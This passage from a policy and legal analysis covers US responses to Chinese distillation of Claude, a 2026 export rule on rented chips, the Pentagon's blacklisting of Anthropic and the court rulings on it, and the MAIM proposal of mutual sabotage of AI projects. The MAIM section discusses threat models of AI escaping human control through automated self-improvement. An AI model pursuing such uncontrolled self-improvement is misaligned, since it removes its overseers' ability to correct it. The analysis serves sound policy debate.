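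The choice of Moonshot raises similar doubts. In February Anthropic had attributed almost four times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to Moonshot. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it knew of. Yet the White House singled out Moonshot, shortly after its new model had alarmed investors. The choice is defensible on security grounds, since a more capable model may well be a greater danger. But a government enforcing a rule against copying would be expected to start with the largest or most dishonest campaign, whether or not the resulting model sold well.

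### The November rule on rented computing power

In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that affects all large Chinese AI developers, including those that nobody has accused of distillation. The rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Until then, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on those chips in other countries' data centres. The rule restricts such renting in several ways:

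- Anyone who sends advanced chips abroad needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit equals the maximum power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).
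- Companies based elsewhere count as Chinese if their ultimate parent is based in China.
- Data centres that already supply such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, which means by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever the customer is, unless the chips are for American companies that meet reporting requirements.
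- Systems that recommend products or posts on shopping sites and social media are exempt because the bureau doesn't consider them a comparable threat.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to stop Chinese companies from using American chips to train advanced models that could support weapons development, espionage and cyberattacks. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing controls. Neither stated purpose relies on distillation. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. The rule therefore should not be read as the sanction that Bessent threatened in July, although it hinders the same companies.

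The bureau also claims that supplying this computing power to Chinese companies was already illegal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a 2023 rule banned exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China. The bureau now reads these words as covering chips in a foreign data centre whose computing power a Chinese company rents. But it had previously told companies that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It had also supported a bill in Congress to extend its authority to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if it already had that authority. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about earlier deals contestable.

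This uncertainty also affects Kratsios's statement about Thailand. If Moonshot owned restricted servers, someone had probably broken a clear rule. If it only rented time on chips in Thailand, the bureau's advice appeared to allow this in July.

It is too early to tell whether the rule will reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers. Its first effects are on contracts and paperwork. Exporters have to ask data centres who their customers are and who owns those customers. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. The rule already applies, though the public can comment on it until January 2027.

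### Security, compliance or punishment

The November rule makes sense as a security measure. It covers companies because of what they could do with the chips, and exempts small renters and a use that the bureau considers harmless. If the aim were to punish distillation, the rule would be badly designed. It burdens Chinese companies that never copied Claude, while a company that did could keep renting chips if it rented only 500. The licence requirements also put pressure on countries, such as Malaysia and Brazil, that did not copy anything. The bureau justifies these requirements by the risk that chips will leak to China, and threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. To justify those penalties, it would have to explain why another country has a duty to help enforce American export law.

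An Entity List entry for Moonshot is harder to defend on security grounds. The company had no lawful access to Claude, so a listing would not close any accounts. K3's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, are available to download, so a listing could not take the model out of circulation. It could slow Moonshot's next model by limiting its access to chips. Anthropic argues that export controls also limit distillation, because developers need advanced chips to do it on a large scale. That is true of training on the copied model's answers, but collecting those answers takes much less computing power. Semafor's technology editor objects that governments can't stop software at the border and should strengthen their own defences instead. Such defences would help against any attacker, but they would not prevent a foreign army from using a model it already has.

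To induce compliance, the government would have to tell Moonshot what it must do to avoid a listing or get off the list. Bessent's warning described the offence but not how to remedy it. The government could have given Moonshot its main evidence, demanded an end to the false accounts and promised not to list the company if independent checks found no more of them. A company that is already listed and sees no way off the list has little to lose by copying, as the experience with Zhipu shows. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, saying its research helped to modernise China's military. Eighteen months later, according to Anthropic's figures, Zhipu was distilling Claude on the same scale that Anthropic had first reported for Moonshot.

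Bessent uses the language of punishment when he talks of theft. If the government listed Moonshot for copying Fable 5 and kept it on the list after the copying stopped, only because Moonshot deserved it, the listing would be a punishment under the definition used here. Kant would deny that the United States has the authority to impose it on a Chinese company. Locke would allow it in principle, but Nozick would first ask for proof of guilt, and the public evidence does not prove that Moonshot distilled Fable 5. The government could meet that objection by bringing the broader charge, for which it has better evidence, and letting Moonshot answer it before an independent panel.

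American law gives more protection to companies that the bureau wants to fine than to those it wants to list. Before the bureau can impose a civil penalty for a past breach of the export rules, it must offer the company a hearing on the record. A data centre operator in Malaysia that rented chips to a Chinese customer in 2024 could therefore cite the bureau's old advice in its defence. Moonshot would have no such opportunity before the bureau listed it, although losing access to American technology could cost it far more than a fine.

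## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and its review in court

On 27 February 2026, four days after Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude, the American government blacklisted Anthropic, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. As an American company, Anthropic could sue, whereas a Chinese company would have had few ways to object. Two federal courts have since reviewed the exclusion and reached different results.

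### Two limits on the use of Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it for top-secret work. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms forbade the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human deciding each attack.

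In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

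The Pentagon replied that elected leaders and their appointees, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also raised practical worries. He said its leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, makes a more moderate case for the Pentagon, accepting that a company may criticise the government and decline its business but arguing that the military faces serious uncertainty if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

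Each side had a reasonable ground for not signing the contract. If they had stopped there, both would only have been refusing to deal.

### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The government then took three steps:

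- President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out.
- About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.
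- In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate statutes.

The older statute, section 3252 of the code that governs the armed forces, dates from a 2010 effort to protect military computer systems and covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* points out that the newer statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a system, add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it.

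A company excluded under the 2018 Act can ask the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, to review the decision, as Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains. On 9 March Anthropic therefore filed one case there and another in California against the remaining measures. The courts gave four main rulings:

| Date in 2026 | Court | What it reviewed | Result |
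|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California | Trump's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252 | Judge Lin suspended them while the case continued |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | The designation under the 2018 Act | Three judges refused to suspend it |
| 27 August | California | The same measures as in March | Judge Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic |
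| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | The designation under the 2018 Act | The judges upheld it by two votes to one |

### Whose motive matters

In her provisional March opinion, Lin wrote that punishing Anthropic for bringing public scrutiny to the government's position was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to MeriTalk. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech.

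In August Lin applied a three-part test. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. She found all three. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

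The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet, not just that it could have. Lin held that it had failed to show this, because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk.

She also found that officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before calling it a danger. This is weaker evidence than she suggests, because a military that depends on a supplier it distrusts has good reason to worry. Michael's message to Amodei the day after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal, is harder to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. By April, other parts of the government were also discussing work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

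Finally, Lin held that section 3252 did not apply to Anthropic in any case. She read the statute as directed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, not at a supplier openly insisting on its contract terms.

The D.C. Circuit considered a broader statute. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude. According to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In the majority's view, it did not matter whether Anthropic could access a model after delivery, because the company could shape the model's behaviour beforehand through training.

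ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition of a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority treated the exclusion much like defence, which can be justified against a danger that is nobody's fault. It set aside Anthropic's motive, not the Pentagon's, and did not hold that the government may punish a critic whenever the critic also meets the statutory definition.

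The majority considered the Pentagon's motive separately, in addressing Anthropic's free speech claim. It found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, and that the company's support for AI regulation did not influence the decision.

The different wording of the two statutes explains only part of the disagreement. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but the same officials made both designations at the same time and for largely the same reasons. It would be odd if they were retaliating under only one statute. The best explanation for the different rulings is that Lin judged the designation together with Trump's ban and Hegseth's announcement, which went far beyond any security need, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain.

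In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed with the majority about whether Anthropic fell within the Act's definition of a supply chain risk, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority read "otherwise manipulate" in that definition to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. All leading AI developers train their models to refuse some requests, so on this reading the Pentagon could treat almost any of them as a risk. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

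### The same burden as punishment and as precaution

Under American law, whether the government may impose a burden often depends on its reason for doing so. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a county in Kansas and regularly criticised the officials who ran it, and they ended his contract. The county could have changed contractors for many reasons, but the Supreme Court held in 1996 that the First Amendment protected him from losing the contract in retaliation for his criticism.

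Federal purchasing rules make the same distinction. They allow agencies to bar a dishonest or incompetent contractor to protect the government, "and not for purposes of punishment". Such a bar generally lasts no more than three years, while the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic under section 3252 had no end date.

Since officials seldom admit to punishing anyone, courts also compare the burden a measure imposes with the danger it is meant to prevent. In 2017 Congress banned federal agencies from using software made by Kaspersky, a Russian security company. Kaspersky argued that Congress had punished it without a trial. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in 2018, because removing the software from government networks was a reasonable way to protect them.

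By this standard, removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems and telling contractors not to use it in their work for the Pentagon both look like precautions. They would have served their purpose even if Anthropic had lost no money. Hegseth's wider boycott is different, because stopping the boot seller from using Claude for its emails protects no military system. The main effect is to hurt Anthropic and warn other companies. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory power to order the boycott.

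The ultimatum in February was an inducement, since Anthropic could have avoided the sanctions by accepting the Pentagon's terms. But in court, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. By that argument, accepting the terms would not have removed the risk, so the exclusion was no longer an inducement, though it could still be a precaution or a punishment.

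A test of motive is weak when officials hide their motives. Lin could rely on angry posts that Trump and Hegseth had published themselves, but a more careful official could blacklist a critic, say nothing in public and file a sober memo about security. Judges would still catch some of these cases by comparing the burden with the danger, but only if they are willing to examine national security claims closely.

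### What notice and hearing Anthropic received

Anthropic knew from the meeting on 24 February that it might be designated, but it did not know what evidence the Pentagon would use. Officials wrote Michael's memo on 2 March, after Hegseth had announced the result. The letter Anthropic received on 4 March took effect at once and gave the company 30 days to ask the Pentagon to reconsider. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued.

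Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. The Pentagon's rules for section 3252 require that assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence, who had no part in the contract talks. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Pentagon then reviewed its own decision and reaffirmed it in June. Locke's worry about people who judge their own cases applies here even though everyone involved held public office.

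An earlier hearing could at least have corrected a mistake. In his memo, Michael claimed that Anthropic might disable or change Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it has no access to models running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. Michael repeated the claim in a court declaration on 17 March, but omitted it from another he submitted a week later.

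The courts disagreed about whether the lack of a hearing mattered. The 2018 Act normally gives a company notice and 30 days to respond before the decision, though officials can act first if national security is urgently at stake. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon had skipped required steps but called the error harmless, reasoning that a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Lin refused to assume that a hearing would have made no difference to the designation under section 3252.

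The Pentagon kept to its decision after dropping its most alarming claim, which is some evidence for the majority's view. But the argument favors officials with closed minds, because the more determined they are to impose a sanction, the easier it is to show that a hearing would have been useless. It is also hard to reconcile with what the D.C. Circuit had held in August, that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice and a chance to answer the unclassified evidence before labelling it a Chinese military company.

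Review after the fact still helped Anthropic a great deal. Lin suspended the broadest measures within four weeks. By then, more than a hundred business customers had raised concerns with the company about the blacklist, and one partner had switched to a competing model for a government contract. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

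The narrower exclusion stayed in force because the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend it. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supplies during a war, and sided with the Pentagon. This was understandable, since judges are poorly placed to choose the military's software in wartime. But if Anthropic eventually wins, it will probably not recover its lost profits, because courts that review federal agencies can usually cancel an unlawful decision but cannot award damages for it. A government that acts before a court rules therefore risks less than a state that takes a mistaken countermeasure, since that state may have to pay for the harm.

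On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the designation under section 3252 and related measures by other agencies.

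### Requests that leave nothing to appeal

Anthropic could challenge the exclusion because the government had issued orders and had to give reasons for them. Governments can also get what they want by asking. In April 2026 the White House reportedly asked Anthropic to limit access to Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic had its own reasons for caution and had already limited the model's release to selected partners for defensive work, so it may have welcomed the request.

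But it came from a government that had blacklisted Anthropic weeks earlier for refusing a demand. A company in that position could reasonably expect a refusal to have consequences, even if nobody mentioned any. If it gives in, there is no order to cancel, no published reason to test and no end date for the restriction. Customers who lose access may not know that the government was involved.

American courts sometimes treat a request as a disguised order. In the 1950s a commission in Rhode Island sent a book distributor notices listing books it considered unsuitable for young people, and police officers visited to ask what he had done in response. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, although the commission had no power to ban a book. The Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), where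 New York's financial regulator had allegedly pressed insurers to drop the gun rights group.

Proving such pressure is hard. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured companies into removing their posts. The Court dismissed their case because they could not show that the officials had caused the removals or were likely to cause more. The companies often had their own reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos. These cases also protect speech, and it is unclear how far they would protect a developer's decision about who may use a model.

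Informal requests are quick, which matters if a model can find dangerous flaws in widely used software, and they let officials share warnings without publishing secrets. A government could keep most of these advantages by recording each request, stating that the company is free to refuse, and setting a date to review the request.

### Powers defined in advance

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the European Union's executive, has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. It can demand documents, test a model and require the provider to reduce the model's risks. If necessary, it can make the provider restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

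The Act separates precaution from punishment more clearly than American law did in Anthropic's case. The Commission can restrict a model without showing that the provider was at fault. It can impose a fine only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and only after telling the provider its preliminary findings and hearing its reply. The fine can reach 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

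The three kinds of pressure give a developer very different protection:

| | Exclusion under the American Act of 2018 | Informal White House request | Restriction under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The head of the agency, here Hegseth | Any official with enough influence | The Commission |
| Test | A supply chain risk that less intrusive measures cannot reduce | None that the developer can check | The restriction must be necessary and appropriate |
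| Hearing | Normally beforehand, but later in urgent cases | None | Normally at least ten working days beforehand, but later in urgent cases |
| Appeal | The D.C. Circuit | Very difficult without an order | The EU's courts, which can suspend the restriction meanwhile |

"Necessary and appropriate" is a vague test, and Kant would object to the Commission investigating, deciding and setting the fine itself. Independent courts can review its decision, though, and cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Act would not have settled the Pentagon's dispute, because it exempts AI systems used only for military purposes.

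The Frontier Act would also allow dangerous models to be suspended, but it is still a bill. American food law shows how such a power could work. If the Food and Drug Administration finds a reasonable probability that a contaminated food will cause serious illness or death, it must first give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily. If the company refuses, the agency can order it to stop selling the food immediately, and must offer it a hearing within two days.

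A hearing within two days would have worked well in Anthropic's case. The Pentagon could still have acted immediately if it truly feared sabotage, and Anthropic could have explained in the first week of March that it had no way to switch Claude off. Someone other than Michael or Hegseth would have had to conduct the hearing for it to do more than the Pentagon's own reconsideration did.

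## The proposal that states deter each other by threatening AI projects

The Pentagon could shut Claude out of its supply chain, but it has no such authority over a laboratory in China, and the Chinese government has none over Anthropic. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect governments to respond by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares training data.

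### From a rival's lead to a threat of sabotage

The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks:

1. AI systems may come to do AI research without human help, an activity that Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion. Each generation would design the next, so a lead of a few months could quickly become enormous.
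2. If the leading state kept control of the result, it could invent weapons faster than anyone else, perhaps including some that would disable its rivals' nuclear forces. No promise of restraint would reassure those rivals.
3. If the leading state lost control, the AI could endanger everybody, including that state's allies.
4. The survival of other states is at risk in both cases, so they will disable the project before it succeeds.
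5. Every state can foresee this, so none will dare to make the attempt.

The argument leaves out a milder case, in which the leading state keeps control but gains only a moderate advantage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that in 2025 China was only about six months behind the United States, could steal an American model, and could protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate. A commenter who defends the MAIM paper under their article accepts that states would have less reason for sabotage if they were confident that the gap would stay small. The case for MAIM therefore depends heavily on the claim that a recursion would widen the gap.

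The threatened response would escalate gradually, from spying and covert disruption to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Gradual escalation gives the other side several chances to stop. To keep the conflict limited, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance what would provoke them and to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only serve consumers. They also suggest letting rivals inspect data centres and building them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

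### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without suffering devastating nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues compare MAIM to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences. A country that could shield itself from retaliation might have been tempted to strike first. Under MAIM, states would similarly leave their AI projects open to sabotage.

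The two threats work differently, though:

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A project that might lead to superintelligence |
| When the response comes | After the attack has begun | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response does | Devastates the attacker | Stops or delays the project |
| What keeps the peace | Each side can still retaliate after a first strike | Each side can reach the other's projects |

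*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper in game theory, puts the value of retaliation into a formula. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage the attacker suffers if it fails, and I the cost of attacking. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize for success is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that I is 1 and D is 100. If the strike has a 50 per cent chance of success, the prize must exceed 102 for the strike to be worthwhile. If the enemy hides enough missiles to cut that chance to 5 per cent, the prize must exceed 1,920. Submarines and hidden missiles made the Cold War safer because they raised this threshold.

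The paper argues that a race to build AI as capable as people has no such safeguard. If the winner controls its AI, the loser can no longer strike back, and if the winner loses control, both are ruined. Because waiting is dangerous, a threat can only work if a state carries it out during the race. MAIM is built around that requirement. But MAIM also gives states a reason to act early and on less evidence, whereas a state with secure nuclear forces can wait until an attack is certain.

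Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because peace then depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, largely accept this description. They say that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation because it is about pre-emption, which they compare to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Its goal, in their view, is the modest one of holding off the most dangerous projects for some years until states can build a system of verification. The comparison with Iran explains how MAIM would work, but it doesn't help to show that MAIM would be lawful, because the legality of the strikes on Iran is disputed.

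### A prediction and a recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney complain that the original paper does not separate its prediction that states will threaten and sabotage each other's AI projects from its recommendation that states organise their relations around this threat. They test only the prediction. According to the comment under their article, the recommendation means that states should keep their AI projects vulnerable to each other even as the technology changes, for instance by concentrating computing power where rivals can find it. A state could even threaten a rival for trying to build a large data centre underground.

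The recommendation needs a moral defence that the prediction does not, because governments that followed it would prepare attacks, announce them and leave their own industries exposed. Following it could also help make the prediction come true. Hendrycks and Khoja expect international norms to become more accepting of sabotage as officials grasp the danger, and a government that adopted MAIM as policy would help bring that change about.

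So far, the evidence for the prediction is mixed. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, reports that China's state security minister described American AI in September as a serious risk to Chinese infrastructure. That shows high-level concern about power grids and networks, but it doesn't show fear of permanent domination. Mazarr finds that most reports on Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analyst's paper for the think tank IAPS, gives the first premise of the prediction about a 70 per cent chance, partly because China's awareness of the stakes is likely to grow. A prediction that depends on several such premises is much less likely to hold, since four premises that each had a 70 per cent chance, given the ones before, would all be true only 24 per cent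 of the time.

Even a government that believed the argument might not act on it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a state might take a similar risk if its rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly. This seems the most plausible version of the prediction, but it makes MAIM depend on states being able to foresee such rapid self-improvement.

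### Seeing the line and drawing it

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states often could not tell whether a rival was close to superintelligence. The United States might notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing towards superintelligence, when it was really preparing a national cloud computing service. American sabotage could then start a needless conflict. A state could also miss a real breakthrough, because better algorithms can produce one without a conspicuous build-up of chips. DeepSeek's R1 model, which needed much less infrastructure than leading American models, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Arnold adds that both sides would have reason to conceal their progress and spread false information about it, and that spies who monitor a project can also steal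 from it.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. David Abecassis argues that this reasoning is circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence. A state would need inspections to know when its rival had crossed the line, but to get them it would first have to make a credible threat to respond when the rival did. To avoid this problem, the state would have to threaten something other than dangerous AI projects, and Abecassis compares doing so to blackmail.

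Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least includes proposals for inspections and regular communication. This is a fair defence of the prediction, because states would fear each other anyway. It is a less convincing defence of the recommendation to threaten sabotage, because a standing threat gives a government a further reason to hide its projects, including harmless ones.

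Even inspectors who could see everything would need to know what to look for. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI research advances in small steps, none of which obviously deserves an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does set a line, which is a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human involvement. But projects would approach that line gradually. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the early stages of such a feedback loop may already have begun, because coding agents now do so much of the engineering work in AI. It would be hard to say whether a project in which people still approve every tenth decision had crossed the line.

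Hendrycks and Khoja add that deterrence can work without precise lines. The United States has hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure, and nobody has tested exactly how much it would tolerate. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence how people behave. But courts decide what "reasonable" means in each case and their decisions guide later ones, which weakens the legal comparison. Under MAIM, each state would decide for itself what the vague words meant, and its rival would learn of that decision only when the sabotage began.

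### Sabotage that comes too late, fails or escalates

Abecassis thinks automated research is about the latest point at which states could draw the line, because AI that can improve itself may be only a short step from a decisive weapon. If this self-improvement took days or weeks, rivals might have no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections estimate it would take months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if those projections turned out to be wrong.

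The sabotage might also fail. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached, according to MIRI. Developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy. In the exercises Abecassis has seen, in which players act out a race between the United States and China, each side usually sabotages the other but only slows it down. A delay may not deter a government that believes it is competing for control of the world.

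If disruption is too weak to deter, the threatening state has to add something worse. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm even if the action succeeds. Abecassis thinks that MAIM would have to shift from denial towards punishment, by threatening targets outside the AI project, and that this would be much more dangerous. "Punishment" here means any added harm, whether or not it is meant to condemn anybody, so much of it would be inducement in the sense used earlier. But the shift matters morally as well as strategically, because disabling a dangerous project removes the danger, while attacking a port or a factory can only put pressure on the government that owns the project.

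Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. Early acts of sabotage would show that worse might follow, steer the rival towards safer methods and force it to spend money on protection. They add that if the rival fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, other states would have ample confirmation of its "belligerent intentions". This last inference is doubtful, because a government that has just suffered sabotage has an obvious innocent reason to protect its data centres, just as B did when it changed its passwords after the break-in. States that treated self-protection as a sign of guilt would misjudge many innocent governments.

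The target may also retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite an American nuclear policy document from 2018 that left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same threat as an example of successful deterrence. If it deters attacks on the power grid, it may also deter attacks on American AI projects, and MAIM would then no longer deter the United States. If the threat failed to deter them, the consequences could be catastrophic. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, compares the AI race in general with Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve, and can crash even if both understand the game perfectly.

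Hendrycks and Khoja accept that these dangers are real but blame them on the AI race itself. They argue that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. In their view, a known series of escalating steps short of war would then be safer than unplanned attacks. The argument has some force if unplanned attacks are the alternative, but governments have other options.

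Two proposals from RAND replace the threat of attack with resilience. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, improve their intelligence gathering, keep pace with each other and make their societies harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a more robust AI industry and better ways to counter AI-enabled military threats, without trying to slow AI down. Both proposals conflict with MAIM. Mazarr, for example, wants states to hide, scatter and fortify parts of their AI infrastructure, which would count as a provocation under MAIM.

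Resilience addresses the fear of a rival's weapons better than the fear that an AI will escape everyone's control, because a promise not to interfere would also protect a reckless project. MIRI would instead draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Inspectors could more easily tell whether a state had crossed that line, but states would have to give up some benefits of advanced AI to respect it. MIRI has since drafted a treaty based on this approach.

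### Defence against a project that has harmed nobody

Under MAIM, the threatening state defines the offence, judges the evidence and carries out the response. These are three of the common judge's four jobs, and nobody does the fourth, which is to end the dispute. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues called such threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression", because the coercion comes from the bid for dominance. They add that states could consider such a bid an act of war.

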